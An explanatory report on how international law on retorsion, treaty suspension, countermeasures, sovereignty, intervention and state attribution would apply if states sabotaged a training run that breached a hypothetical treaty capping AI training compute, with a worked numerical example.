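# International law on countermeasures and self-help against violators of an AI agreement

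## What can a state lawfully do when another state breaks an agreement?

International law on countermeasures and self-help governs what a state may do, on its own authority, to make another state keep its legal obligations. States and courts worked out the rules in disputes over trade, air routes, rivers and embassies. The same rules would apply to an AI agreement, meaning a treaty in which states accept limits on developing artificial intelligence, such as a cap on the size of training runs (the computations that set a model's parameters). If one party cheated, another might want to go beyond protest and sabotage the forbidden work by delaying, corrupting or destroying it, through cyber means or otherwise. Sabotage is one of several possible responses, and most of the others raise fewer legal problems.

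### Why states enforce the law themselves

When a state breaks an agreement, there is hardly any equivalent of the courts and officials that can enforce a lease against a tenant. The International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, can decide a dispute only if both states have accepted its jurisdiction, and it has no officials to enforce its judgments. The UN Security Council can order measures that bind every UN member, but only to maintain or restore international peace and security, and any of its five permanent members can veto them.

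The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, can both veto Security Council decisions. Under the UN Charter, a party to a dispute must abstain when the Council votes on ways to settle it peacefully, but not when the Council votes on sanctions or force. The Council could therefore act against a small state that broke an AI agreement, but could hardly act against the United States or China, whose compliance would matter most.

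In *Countermeasures in international law and their role in cyberspace*, Dias (2024) describes enforcement as decentralised, with each state responding to violations of its own rights within the limits set by international law. The study opens with Costa Rica, where a wave of ransomware (software that locks a victim's data until the victim pays) hit public agencies between April and June 2022. Tax and customs systems stopped, teachers went unpaid and doctors could not open patients' records. Costa Rica refused to pay the $25 million ransom, declared a national emergency and asked Microsoft, the United States, Israel and Spain for technical help.

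The attackers were two criminal groups based in Russia. If a state was legally responsible for the attacks, or for failing to stop them, Costa Rica could have gone further by disabling the servers behind the attacks, freezing that state's assets or withholding payments it owed that state. These measures would have been lawful only if a state was responsible, and the same condition would apply if a private company broke the limits in an AI agreement.

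### The lawful responses, from mildest to gravest

**Retorsion** is an unfriendly act that breaks no legal obligation. Expelling another country's diplomats after a spying scandal is retorsion, since a host state may send diplomats home at any time without giving reasons. Because the act is already lawful, the state does not have to prove that anyone broke a rule.

The obvious form of retorsion against a violator of an AI agreement would be to stop selling it chips. The United States already restricts such sales for reasons of its own. In November 2026 the Commerce Department announced new export controls on AI and semiconductors. Dent (2026), in *The Gulf Is America's Next AI Security Test*, calls them the most serious effort so far to close the loopholes in the older rules, though significant ones remain. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the H200, a second-tier chip from the American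 company Nvidia, is still the most advanced that China can buy under licence, and that China had ordered few of them while it tried to build its own supply (Reuters, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). An export ban has little effect on a state with other sources and none on chips that are already running.

An export ban is not always retorsion, which is an unfriendly but lawful act. Members of the World Trade Organization have accepted general rules against banning exports, so a member that cut off another might need to rely on the security exception in Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade. Dias lists such treaty exceptions as a separate legal basis, and adds that states rarely state the legal basis for their actions, which makes it hard to tell afterwards which one they relied on.

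**Suspension for material breach** comes from Article 60 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, the 1969 treaty about how treaties work. If two neighbours agree by treaty to open their fishing grounds to each other's boats, and one then shuts its waters, the other may suspend the treaty and shut its own. A breach is material if it is a repudiation of the treaty that the Convention does not allow, or a violation of a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. A cap on AI training would almost certainly be essential to an agreement whose purpose was to limit training.

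With more than two parties the rules are more elaborate:

- The other parties can suspend or terminate the treaty if they all agree, either towards the violator alone or altogether.
- A party that the breach specially affects can suspend the treaty between itself and the violator.
- Any party can suspend its own performance if the treaty is of a kind where a material breach by one radically changes the position of all. Lawyers usually give disarmament treaties as the example.

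The United States never ratified the Convention, but the International Court of Justice has treated Article 60 as largely a statement of customary law. Under the Convention's procedure, the suspending state notifies the other parties and, except in cases of special urgency, waits at least three months for objections, which can be long enough for a large training run to finish.

Article 60 has a worse problem than delay as a way to enforce an AI agreement, because suspension frees the law-abiding state to train above the cap too. The threat of suspension might deter a violator, but carrying it out would restart the race that the parties signed the treaty to stop. Suspension also does not permit sabotage, because the general rules against outside interference in a state do not come from the AI agreement and stay in force without it.

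A **countermeasure** is a normally unlawful act that the law excuses because it aims to make a state that broke the law comply again. A typical example is freezing a foreign government's bank deposits in breach of an investment treaty. The treaty stays in force, and the state taking the measure must resume performing it once the other state complies. A state can respond to a breach of one treaty by withholding performance of another, or use a cyber operation to respond to a wrong that had nothing to do with computers. Countermeasures must meet strict conditions, including proportionality and a ban on using force.

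The right to take countermeasures is widely accepted. States have taken such measures since the 1800s, although the term only became common around 1980. An arbitral tribunal confirmed the right in a dispute between France and the United States over air services, holding that a state may "affirm its rights through 'counter-measures'". In 1997 the International Court of Justice rejected Czechoslovakia's diversion of the Danube as disproportionate but, as Dias points out, did not question that an injured state may take countermeasures. Governments seldom use the term openly, though the European Union does in its Anti-Coercion Instrument, a regulation on responding to economic pressure from outside. Anyone who wants to defend sabotage of a forbidden training run would naturally start with countermeasures, because they are the only general legal excuse based on another state's breach.

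A state can plead **necessity** even if no other state has breached an obligation. The plea excuses a state for breaking an obligation when that is the only way to avert a grave and imminent peril. For example, fire crews might cross a border without permission to stop a forest fire that is about to reach a town on their own side. The conditions for the plea are narrow because the neighbour has to put up with the intrusion even though it may have done nothing wrong.

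Under Article 51 of the UN Charter, a state that suffers an armed attack may use military force in **self-defence**, alone or with allies. Breaking a treaty is not in itself an armed attack, however dangerous the treaty's subject.

**Security Council action** can be milder than self-defence or much more severe. Once the Council finds a threat to the peace, it can order sanctions or authorise force. After Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, the Council imposed a trade embargo within days and authorised force that November. The Council need not find a treaty breach, so in principle it could act against AI development in a state that had never signed an AI agreement. The obstacle is that any of the five permanent members can veto Council action.

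The list is ordered only roughly by severity. A countermeasure that freezes billions in assets may do more harm than an intrusion under a plea of necessity, and on the more common view a state does not have to try gentler responses first.

### Where the rules are written down

The law of countermeasures is mostly custom, meaning general practice that states follow because they accept it as law. Custom binds states without a signature, but unlike treaties such as the UN Charter and the Vienna Convention, it has no official text. To find out what it requires, lawyers rely on three kinds of document, none of which is binding in itself.

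The Articles on State Responsibility are the most authoritative source on this question. The International Law Commission, a UN body of 34 legal experts, completed them in 2001 after decades of work, and its yearbook (2007) prints them with a commentary on each. Articles 4 to 11 cover attribution, meaning whose conduct counts as a state's own. Articles 20 to 25 list six circumstances that excuse a breach: consent, self-defence, countermeasures, force majeure (an irresistible force), distress and necessity. Articles 49 to 54 set limits on countermeasures. The UN General Assembly took note of the Articles but never turned them into a treaty. Their authority comes from how closely they match custom, which is what states do and accept as law, and courts, including the International Court of Justice, cite them regularly. The match is imperfect, and Dias says only that their conditions for countermeasures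 "mostly" reflect custom.

The Tallinn Manual 2.0, published in 2017, applies general international law to cyber operations. Its expert authors were brought together by the Cooperative Cyber Defence Centre of Excellence, a NATO-affiliated research centre in Tallinn. Jensen, a member of the group, explains how they worked in an article also titled *The Tallinn Manual 2.0*. All the experts had to agree on every rule, and a commentary under each rule recorded where they differed. More than fifty states commented on drafts, including all five permanent members of the Security Council, but the experts could ignore the comments because the manual was meant to give their own view of the law as it stood in June 2016. An earlier edition had been criticised for relying mainly on Western specialists in the law of war, so the second group included members from China, Thailand, Japan and Belarus.

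The commentary is often more useful than the rules because it shows where a government lawyer could expect an argument. For instance, some of the experts thought an injured state must try cyber retorsion before cyber countermeasures if retorsion would probably work. They did not persuade the rest, so the requirement did not become a rule.

In late 2020 the Tallinn centre announced a five-year project to produce a third edition of the Tallinn Manual. The project would revise the existing chapters to reflect what states had done and said since 2017. On that timetable, the new edition would appear in 2026 at the earliest.

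States have expressed their views mostly in national positions, which are published statements of how they interpret international law in cyberspace. The University of Exeter's *New crucial guidance to empower nations to develop legal positions* presents a handbook for officials drafting these statements, which the handbook treats as a factor in both the development of customary law and the interpretation of treaties. Because states conduct most cyber operations in secret, a published position may be the only public evidence of what a government thinks it may lawfully do, or what others may lawfully do to it.

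Most NATO allies have taken a position on the law of cyber operations, either individually or through the European Union. According to ComplexDiscovery's *NATO allies converge on the law of cyber operations*, which summarises a study by Agnes Kasper and Karine Veersalu for the Tallinn centre, 17 of the 32 allies had issued their own positions by early 2026. Another ten were covered only by a joint declaration that the European Union adopted in November 2024. Albania, Iceland, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Turkey had published nothing. The positions vary in detail, and Kasper and Veersalu caution against reading silence on a point as agreement. The study also leaves out China because it covers only NATO allies, and this is a larger difficulty for an AI agreement.

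If the Manual conflicts with a government's own position, the position is the better guide to how that government will argue. It also does more to shape the law over time, because states make the customary law that scholars can only describe.

### A hypothetical breach

None of this law appears to have been applied yet to a real case about AI training, and no agreement between governments appears to cap such training. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, but the dialogue is for exchanging views, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026). The closest thing to a limit is a November 2026 understanding between Presidents Trump and Xi that humans should be involved in military decisions that use AI. According to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026), neither side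 has explained how it will work.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), one of the existing drafts, proposes to prohibit any training run above 10^24 FLOP. FLOP (floating-point operations) are the elementary calculations that a chip performs on numbers, and their total measures how much computing went into a model. Under the draft, a state promises to stay below the cap and not to let anyone in its jurisdiction exceed it. This report can use that cap in a worked example.

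Suppose that State A and State B have both accepted this cap. A company in State B secretly starts a training run on 10,000 chips, each equivalent to an H100, an Nvidia chip that serves as the usual unit of AI computing capacity. One H100 can perform about 990 teraFLOP, or 990 trillion operations, per second. In practice chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so assume that the company gets 40% of the theoretical maximum. The rate is then

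10,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second,

or about 3.4 × 10^23 FLOP per day. At that rate the run passes the cap on about day 3. The company is aiming for 10^25 FLOP, ten times the cap, and would get there on about day 29.

State A detects the run on day 10. By then the company has used about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, more than three times what the treaty allows and about a third of what it plans to use. Scher and colleagues estimate that training the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took roughly 4 × 10^24 FLOP, an amount the run would reach on about day 12. They put the 2025 price of 16 H100s at about $500,000, so the company's chips would have cost over $300 million.

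State A has four options for direct action. The table describes them by their effects, assuming that State A acts on day 10 and the company resumes as soon as it can.

| Option | What the company keeps | When it could reach 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| A ten-day pause | The chips and all the work so far | About day 39 |
| Loss of the work done so far | The chips | About day 39 |
| Permanent disabling of the chips | The work so far | After about 19 more days of computing, once it has replaced the chips |
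| A missile strike | Whatever survives, with possible deaths among staff | Depends on what survives |

On day 10, the pause and the loss of work would each set the company back ten days. The pause leaves it with a partly trained model that is already over the cap. If it loses the work instead, it has nothing that breaks the treaty, although it will pass the cap again on about day 13 if it restarts at once.

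The longer State A spends on warnings and negotiation, the more damage it does if it then wipes out the work. Suppose it spends ten days on them and acts on day 20. A ten-day pause still moves the finish to about day 39, but wiping out the work on day 20 moves it to about day 49 and destroys twice as much computation as it would have on day 10.

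## Does sabotaging a training run break international law in the first place?

State A needs to justify sabotage as a countermeasure only if the act would otherwise be unlawful. If sabotaging a training run breaks no rule of international law, it is retorsion, and State A could sabotage a run in State B even if the two had no AI agreement. State B would be equally free to sabotage runs in State A, and neither could lawfully respond with a countermeasure, because countermeasures require a prior wrongful act.

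Rule 3 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0, which Jensen quotes, allows a state to conduct cyber activities in its international relations unless a rule binding on it forbids them. Sabotage short of force is most likely to break either the duty to respect another state's sovereignty (Rule 4) or the ban on intervening in another state's affairs (Rule 66).

### Three views of sovereignty

Sovereignty is a state's authority over its own territory, including the computers there and the people who run them. Rule 4 forbids cyber operations "that violate the sovereignty of another State". Lawfare's *Defend Forward and Sovereignty* calls this rule, taken alone, "banal and unobjectionable", since some operations, such as those that amount to force, plainly violate sovereignty. Governments have given three answers to the harder question of whether sovereignty forbids anything that the bans on force and intervention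 do not already cover.

France and the African Union take the strictest view, that a state breaches another's sovereignty by entering its computer systems without permission, regardless of the effects. Visek (2024), in *International Law and Cyberspace*, quotes the common position that the African Union's 55 members adopted in January 2024, under which "any unauthorised access by a State" to infrastructure on foreign territory is unlawful. France counts any cyberattack on French digital systems as a breach, according to *Sovereignty*, a page in CCDCOE's online collection of national positions. China may belong in this group, since its 2021 statement lists "unauthorized penetration" of another state's networks among possible violations. However, the same sentence also mentions disruption and damage, which a lawyer could read as further requirements.

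Most Western governments judge a remote operation by its effects, as the Tallinn experts did. On this view, it breaches sovereignty if it causes physical damage, makes equipment or software stop working, or interferes with inherently governmental functions such as elections and tax collection. The experts added that an agent who carries out the operation while physically in the other country breaches its sovereignty whatever the effects. Governments in this group disagree about how serious the effects must be. Canada thinks an operation is probably lawful if the victim only has to reboot or reinstall an operating system. Costa Rica, the target of the 2022 ransomware attacks, sees a breach when an operating system or database stops working as intended, whoever owns the equipment.

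The United Kingdom accepts that the bans on force and intervention apply in cyberspace, but denies that sovereignty is a separate rule that prohibits anything more. In April 2024 Visek, then the US State Department's acting legal adviser, knew of no other state that had said this. The United States has not committed itself, and Visek said that it "continues to study" exactly when a cyber operation violates sovereignty. A predecessor had said much the same in 2016.

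According to ComplexDiscovery's summary of Kasper and Veersalu's survey, NATO allies disagree less about outcomes than about theory. Most would probably call an operation a breach if it caused substantial harm on another state's territory, such as physical damage or injury, but not if its effects were negligible. They would judge everything in between case by case. The survey also reports "some support" from the United States for the British view, which is more than Visek was willing to say.

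*The AI Sovereignty Paradox* (Kurosaki, 2026) attributes much of the split to self-interest. A strict rule protects a state's own networks but also limits what its agencies may do in other countries' networks. African states have mostly been targets, so they gain from a strict rule. Britain would lose, because its signals intelligence agency, GCHQ, would have to justify intrusions that cause no damage.

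### A pause, corrupted data and disabled chips

Suppose State A enters the company's systems remotely on day 10 of the forbidden run. The table shows whether this would breach State B's sovereignty under each view. The United States has no row because it has not chosen a view.

| View of sovereignty | Ten-day pause | Corrupted training data | Disabled chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any unauthorised access is a breach (France, African Union) | Breach | Breach | Breach |
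| Only certain harmful effects are a breach (Tallinn Manual, most Western states) | Disputed | Disputed, and hard to prove at first | Breach |
| Sovereignty is not a separate rule (United Kingdom) | No breach | No breach | No breach |

The pause is the most borderline case for a government that looks at effects. The company loses about 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP of computing, far more than it would lose to a reboot, but afterwards every chip works and nothing has to be replaced. Canada would ask whether the harm was significant and resembled the harm from physical damage. Costa Rica's test is easier to meet, since the system does not work as intended for ten days.

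Corrupted data may cause no visible harm for weeks. State A might corrupt the data on day 10, and the company might notice only when the run ends on day 29. If the company kept a copy of the model from day 10, it would have to repeat 19 days of computing and would finish on about day 48. That delay is longer than the one from the ten-day pause, yet State B's lawyers could not have pointed to any damage on day 10. Germany accepts that substantial software faults may breach sovereignty, which would help State B once the fault appeared. Kurosaki argues that this protection comes largely after the event, because nobody can demonstrate the impairment until the model misbehaves.

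Disabling the chips is a much clearer violation. Canada and Costa Rica both say an operation violates sovereignty if it forces the victim to replace physical components, and this one destroys over $300 million worth of them. Even under the British view, it could still be prohibited intervention or, on this scale, a use of force.

The rule against interfering with governmental functions has little relevance when a private company is training a model for private customers. The answer could change if the company were training the model for State B's armed forces. Canada counts national defence, and the services it depends on, among those functions, and does not require physical damage or loss of functionality for a violation if the harm to the function is significant.

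### When sabotage becomes intervention

Every state that recognises a ban on intervention, including the United Kingdom, applies it only to interference that is coercive and concerns a matter the other state may decide freely. Lawyers call such matters the state's protected domain, or *domaine réservé*. The International Court of Justice set out both requirements in 1986, in a case that Nicaragua brought over American support for armed rebels. The court's examples of protected matters were a state's choice of political, economic, social and cultural system and its foreign policy. Without a treaty on the subject, a national policy on AI would almost certainly be a protected matter too.

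Coercion is harder to define, and the positions in CCDCOE's *Prohibition of intervention* fall roughly into two groups. Austria, the Netherlands and Norway say that one state coerces another by compelling it to act as it otherwise would not. Australia and New Zealand say that depriving the other state of control over a protected matter is enough. The African Union's test is looser than either, since a policy designed to restrain another state's will can be coercive even if it leaves that state some choice.

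The choice of test matters most for secret sabotage. If State A corrupts the data and tells nobody, State B's government feels no pressure to change its policy because it does not know that anything has happened, so it is hard to say that it was compelled. Under the Australian test, State B has a better argument that it has lost control of part of its AI programme, provided State A intended that result. The Tallinn experts did not settle whether a state can be coerced without knowing it, though Jensen reports that most of them thought it could. They agreed that a failed attempt could still be intervention. They also agreed that economic sanctions were not intervention, which supports treating a ban on chip sales as the safer course.

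By contrast, if State A openly announces that it has paused the run and offers to let the chips restart once State B enforces the cap, it is trying to change State B's behaviour, which is coercion on either test. A countermeasure must have the same purpose, so any evidence State A gives that it acted to restore compliance also helps State B show coercion.

### The case that careful sabotage breaks no rule

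Gary Corn, a former senior legal adviser to US Cyber Command, and Jensen argued in a 2024 book chapter that the United States could sabotage Chinese AI development without breaking international law. The chapter, which they summarize in the Lieber Institute's *Lieber Studies Big Data Volume*, is about operations against the data that China uses to train AI. They do not recommend such operations.

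Their argument assumes there is no AI agreement, so there is no treaty breach to respond to. They also conclude that China's AI research is extremely unlikely to amount to a use of force or an imminent armed attack on the United States, and in most cases is not intervention either. That rules out self-defence and, in most cases, countermeasures. Without either excuse, the sabotage has to be lawful in itself.

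They reason that cyber sabotage, like espionage, is not unlawful in itself. Corrupting training data is unlikely to amount to force. Whether it is intervention depends on the United States' aim. It might be coercive if the aim were to dictate China's actions or take away a choice that belongs to China. The source of the data and its value to AI development would also matter. An operation that avoids those aims, they write, could slow Chinese AI "without crossing any international law thresholds".

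The summary considers whether the operation breaks the bans on force and intervention, but not whether it breaks a separate rule of sovereignty. For France, Germany and the African Union, which recognize such a rule, the argument therefore leaves out the rule most likely to apply. The omission is consistent with Corn's and Jensen's earlier writing. In 2017 Corn described a view of sovereignty as a background principle that other rules put into effect, and Jensen argued that its content varies between land, sea, air, space and cyberspace according to what states do in each. If either view is right, the argument is strong for an operation that corrupts data and weaker for one that disables chips, because the damage brings it much closer to a use of force.

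Corn and Jensen also describe past peacetime sabotage, including Germany's destruction of a munitions depot in New York harbour in 1916 and the faulty software that the United States passed to the Soviet Union in the early 1980s. These cases show that states commit sabotage, but they are poor evidence that the law allows it, because a government that sabotages in secret and denies it does not claim a right to do so. Kurosaki cites the International Court of Justice's holding in the Nicaragua case that breaches do not weaken a customary rule unless the state claims a right to act as it did.

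### Is the law becoming stricter?

Kurosaki, a professor of international law at Tohoku University in Japan, agrees with much of this as a description of current law. Kurosaki thinks corrupting training data mostly falls below the thresholds of governments that judge an operation by its effects, and that it also falls outside the British reading of intervention. But Kurosaki expects AI to push states towards the French and African view.

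The article describes two pressures. The first is that governments have begun to treat AI systems as national security assets. By January 2026, nearly 130 national programmes in more than 50 countries aimed to build AI free of foreign control. The United States leads Pax Silica, a group whose 24 signatories have promised to protect sensitive technology from "undue access, influence, or control". The second pressure is technical. A rule that applies only after visible damage does little for the owner of a stolen or secretly corrupted model, so states with valuable models have reason to want a rule against the intrusion itself.

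This is better as an explanation of why governments might change their minds than as evidence that they have. Export controls and declarations about protecting AI show that a government values its models, but they do not commit it to the view that entering a foreign network is unlawful. Kurosaki accepts that domestic legislation is not in itself evidence of what a state believes international law requires. The United States has also opposed a dedicated group on international law within the UN's new permanent forum on cyber issues.

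Visek wrote in 2024 that only a few states had suggested the strict view, but one of those statements was the African Union's, made on behalf of 55 states. The number of supporting states does not settle customary law by itself, because the practice of the states most affected also matters. For AI training, those would include the United States and China.

A ban on unauthorised access would also not cover cases where corrupted data reached the company without anyone entering its network. The French position could cover them, because it extends to effects that another state produces on French territory by digital means.

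Kurosaki's argument does show a drawback of Corn and Jensen's. If a government defends secretly corrupting foreign training data as lawful, it has little basis for calling the same act unlawful, or for taking countermeasures against it, when the target is one of its own companies. The United States has much to lose from this because its companies own many of the world's most valuable AI models.

### Does joining an AI agreement change the answer?

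An AI agreement could narrow the protection State B gets from the ban on intervention, which covers only matters a state may decide freely. State B could decide how much computing its companies used before the agreement, but once it has accepted a cap of 10^24 FLOP, it is no longer free to let them exceed it. Jensen reports that the Tallinn experts agreed more generally that the protected domain "may shrink" as states commit cyber matters to international regulation. On that reasoning, State A could coerce State B to stop the forbidden run without breaching the ban on intervention. Ireland's 2023 position leads to a similar result by excluding lawful countermeasures from the definition of intervention.

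Costa Rica seems to disagree. Its position protects a state's basic choices "irrespective of a State's new undertakings under international law", perhaps out of concern that each new treaty would otherwise expose more of a state's domestic affairs to foreign pressure. But the Court's phrase about matters that a state may decide freely fits the Tallinn experts' reading better. Even under that reading, State A judges State B's compliance at its own risk. If State A misread the evidence and the run was below the cap, State B was still free to conduct it, and State A may have intervened unlawfully.

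State B would also give up only the freedom the agreement covers. The company could lawfully use the same 10,000 chips to train smaller models or run existing ones, and permanently disabling the chips would stop that work too. A pause limited to the forbidden run fits the argument much better. A state that never joined the agreement would keep all of its freedom of choice.

The agreement does much less to weaken State B's claim that sabotage violates its sovereignty. State B's promise to respect a cap does not give other parties permission to enter its computers, which it would have to grant separately. France and the African Union would therefore still regard every remote intrusion as a breach, and governments that judge intrusions by their effects would still object to the disabled chips. The United Kingdom could disagree, because it recognises no separate rule of sovereignty. If the agreement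 also takes the forbidden run out of State B's protected domain, the rule against intervention would not forbid sabotage of that run short of force either. On that reading, State A would not need to justify the sabotage as a countermeasure.

If State A disables the chips, most governments that have published a position would probably call the act unlawful unless State A has an excuse. To justify the act as a countermeasure, State A must show that State B broke the agreement first.

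## What counts as a breach of an AI agreement, and how must it be attributed to a state?

A state commits a wrongful act when conduct that is legally its own breaches an obligation it has at the time. In its commentary on Article 2 of the Articles on State Responsibility, the International Law Commission adds that neither damage nor intent to harm is necessary unless the particular obligation requires it. State A would therefore not have to show that the company's model had hurt anyone, or that State B's government meant to cheat. It would, however, have difficulty attributing the company's conduct to State B, because the company is private.

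The company has not broken the agreement, because only states are parties to it. Private developers also have no obligation under human rights law to take precautions against AI as a threat to human existence, according to *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a study of states' duties to regulate AI. Countermeasures are available only against states, so State A must show either that the run was State B's own act or that State B failed in a duty to stop it.

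### When the run is the state's own act

Under Article 4, a state is responsible for whatever its organs do in an official capacity, at every level of government. This covers a provincial government's laboratory as well as the defence ministry's, even if the constitution gives the central government no power over the provincial one. The state is also responsible when its officials disobey orders. In 1929 a claims commission held Mexico responsible for two officers who tried to extort money from a French national named Caire, took him to a barracks and shot him, because they had acted under cover of their official status. If scientists at a state laboratory disobeyed orders and took a run past the cap, State B would still be responsible.

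It can be harder to prove that officials were involved at all. In *Scenario 05* of the International cyber law: interactive toolkit, an online set of worked legal problems, investigators trace part of a cyberattack to the network of another country's general staff, but that alone does not make the attack that state's act. It becomes that state's act when they identify two serving military officers among the attackers, even though the officers' government insists that they acted on their own outside working hours. Like the network trace, finding the company's chips in a government building would not prove who was using them.

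A private company's conduct also counts as the state's under Article 5 if domestic law gives the company governmental authority and the company is using that authority at the time. The Commission gives the example of a railway company with police powers. The state answers for how the company uses those powers, but not for how it sells tickets. If State B put a company in charge of licensing training runs, State B would answer for a licence the company wrongly granted, but not for a model the company trained to sell.

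Under Article 8, an ordinary company's conduct is attributed to a state if the company acted on the state's instructions or under its direction or control. Any one of these is enough, but it must relate to the forbidden conduct itself. The International Court of Justice set a high standard for control in the Nicaragua case. It held the United States responsible for subsidising and supplying the contra rebels, but not for the rebels' own abuses, because there was no proof that the United States had "effective control" of the operations in which those abuses happened. The toolkit explains effective control as control over how an operation begins, proceeds and ends.

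The UN's criminal tribunal for the former Yugoslavia used a looser test in 1999, "overall control", which is met if a state finances or equips a group and helps to plan its operations. Supporters of the test apply it only to organised groups. The International Court of Justice declined to use it for state responsibility in 2007, and Brazil, the Netherlands and Norway have expressly adopted the effective control test for cyber operations.

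State B could subsidise the company's electricity, help it buy chips and promise to buy the finished model without having effective control of the run. Even full state ownership would not be enough, because the law generally treats a state-owned company as separate from the state. The run would be attributable to State B if the government used its ownership to obtain a particular result, for example if a minister told the board to start the run. Outsiders would rarely learn of such an instruction. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) leaves open how to tell whether a company's violation is "government-backed", and suggests that reporting requirements might help.

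Under Article 11, a state can also make private conduct its own afterwards by acknowledging and adopting it. The militants who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979 at first acted privately. The occupation became Iran's own act once Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved it and decided to continue it. Praise alone is not adoption, so if State B's president called the company's model a national triumph, the run would still be private. But if the government moved the half-trained model to a state laboratory and ordered the staff to finish it, it would have adopted the run.

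Rules 15 to 17 of the Tallinn Manual 2.0 restate these tests for cyber operations. The tests also apply to State A, so if it told a contractor to sabotage the run, the sabotage would be State A's act.

### The duty to stop private training

A well-drafted agreement would make most of these questions unnecessary. The draft by Scher and colleagues adds a wider duty to the promise not to let anyone exceed the cap, under which each party "prohibits and prevents" forbidden AI development within its borders. The wrongful act is then State B's own failure to do so. Officials neglected to pass a law, inspect the site or stop the run, and their omissions are plainly attributable to State B. State A does not have to prove any link between those officials and the company.

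There is a good precedent from the American Civil War, when a private British shipyard built the warship *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to attack Union merchant ships. Britain was neutral and had not ordered the ship, but in 1872 an arbitral tribunal in Geneva awarded the United States $15.5 million for the damage done by the *Alabama* and other raiders, because Britain had not used due diligence to stop them. The tribunal rejected Britain's argument that its laws had given it too little power to act. State B could not rely on gaps in its own AI legislation either.

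The Commission notes that duties of prevention usually require a state to take all reasonable or necessary measures, but not to guarantee success, a standard known as due diligence. In a 2010 case between Argentina and Uruguay over pulp mills on a shared river, the International Court of Justice held that a state must adopt appropriate rules and also be vigilant in enforcing them against private operators. In 2011 the seabed chamber of the International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea advised that riskier activities require stricter diligence. The preamble to Scher and colleagues' draft warns that superintelligence would lead to the deaths of all people, so its parties could hardly defend a relaxed standard.

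State B might reply that it did not know about the run. In the Corfu Channel case of 1949, mines in Albanian waters had damaged British warships. The court accepted that a state does not necessarily know everything that happens on its territory, but it held Albania responsible because nobody could have laid the mines without Albania's knowledge. Ignorance would be a weak defence for a site with 10,000 chips. Scher and colleagues think foreign intelligence services could probably locate a data centre of about that size, and State B has better tools at home. It can require owners to report their chips, examine sales records and question the technicians who build data centres. The defence would be much stronger for a cluster of fewer than 100 chips, which Scher and colleagues expect to be quite hard to find.

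Once State A shares what it knows on day 10, State B can no longer claim that it was unaware of the run. The draft requires a party that discovers a forbidden run to report and halt it. If State B stops the run the next day and can show that its inspectors had been competent, it can fairly argue that it never breached its duty to prevent the run, but it loses that argument if it delays for a week.

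The drafters could remove this argument by making each party guarantee that no run in its territory exceeds the cap. State B would then be in breach from about day 3, however hard it had tried. This would simplify State A's case, but it would also expose an honest government to countermeasures because a company had deceived it. Parts of the draft come close to such a guarantee. Each party "ensures" that large groups of chips are in declared facilities, and must report any run above a lower threshold before it starts. A tribunal could read those duties more strictly than the promise not to "permit" forbidden training.

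The wording also affects when the breach begins. Under Article 14 of the Articles on State Responsibility, a state breaches a duty to prevent an event when the event occurs. Poor policing would therefore not breach State B's duty to prevent forbidden training until a company passed the cap. But the draft also requires each party to prohibit such training, and a party that didn't prohibit it could be in breach even if no company trained anything.

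### How sure must State A be?

The Articles on State Responsibility set no standard of proof, and the Commission left evidence entirely outside their scope. Courts choose their own standards, and tend to ask for more certainty when the accusation is graver:

- In Bosnia's case against Serbia in 2007, the International Court of Justice required "fully conclusive" evidence that a state had committed genocide. For the charge of failing to prevent it, the court asked for a high level of certainty appropriate to the seriousness of the allegation.
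- The Iran-United States Claims Tribunal, which handles disputes arising from the 1979 revolution, has asked for "reasonable certainty" about who acted and how they were connected to the state.
- In the Corfu Channel case, the court let Britain rely on circumstantial evidence because Albania controlled the place where any direct evidence would be. The inferences still had to leave no room for reasonable doubt.

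A state can fail to prove attribution even with good evidence. In 2003 the court considered evidence that Iran had laid the mine that damaged an American warship. It found the evidence highly suggestive but not conclusive, which was not enough to support the United States' claim of self-defence.

State A would be acting before any court had looked at its evidence. According to the toolkit, the usual standard for such decisions is reasonableness, meaning that a state must act as a reasonable state would in similar circumstances. It should consider how reliable, direct and specific its information is, and how important the right at stake is. Some governments refer instead to a "sufficient level of confidence" or "sufficient certainty".

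State A would not have to publish its evidence. The toolkit lists eleven states that have said so in their national positions, including Finland, France, Germany, Israel, the United Kingdom and the United States. States sometimes publish it anyway as a matter of policy. State A might want to, because the other parties would otherwise have to take its word that the sabotage was a response to a real breach.

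Careful reasoning does not protect a state that turns out to be wrong about a breach. The Commission warns in its commentary that a state taking countermeasures "acts at its peril". If there was no breach, State A's sabotage was itself unlawful, and State B could demand reparation or take countermeasures of its own. The Commission rejects the idea that a mistaken belief is enough, although one passage in the air services award between France and the United States seems to support it by allowing each state to establish "for itself its legal situation" towards others. The tribunal in that case did not have to decide what follows from a mistake, because France had broken the agreement.

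In the running example, State A could know how many chips are running and still be wrong that a breach has occurred. Suppose it knows that 10,000 chips have been working for ten days, but cannot see what they are computing. At the assumed 40% of their maximum, the chips would have performed 3.4 × 10^24 FLOP, which would exceed the cap if it all went into a single training run. If it were divided equally among four separate runs, each would use about 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP, and none would exceed the cap. A single run would also stay below the cap if the chips had averaged less than about 12% of their maximum. The chips might also be running an existing model to answer customers' questions, which is not training.

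The same kind of mistake could happen on a national scale. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises a proposal for rival powers to deter each other from seeking AI dominance by threatening sabotage. In one of its examples, the United States sees China stockpiling advanced chips for a national cloud computing service, wrongly concludes that China is racing ahead, and activates its sabotage plans. The article also considers the opposite error, in which intelligence agencies miss a new model design that needs no unusual number of chips. A legal rule that holds State A responsible for acting on false alarms encourages it to wait, which makes this second error more dangerous.

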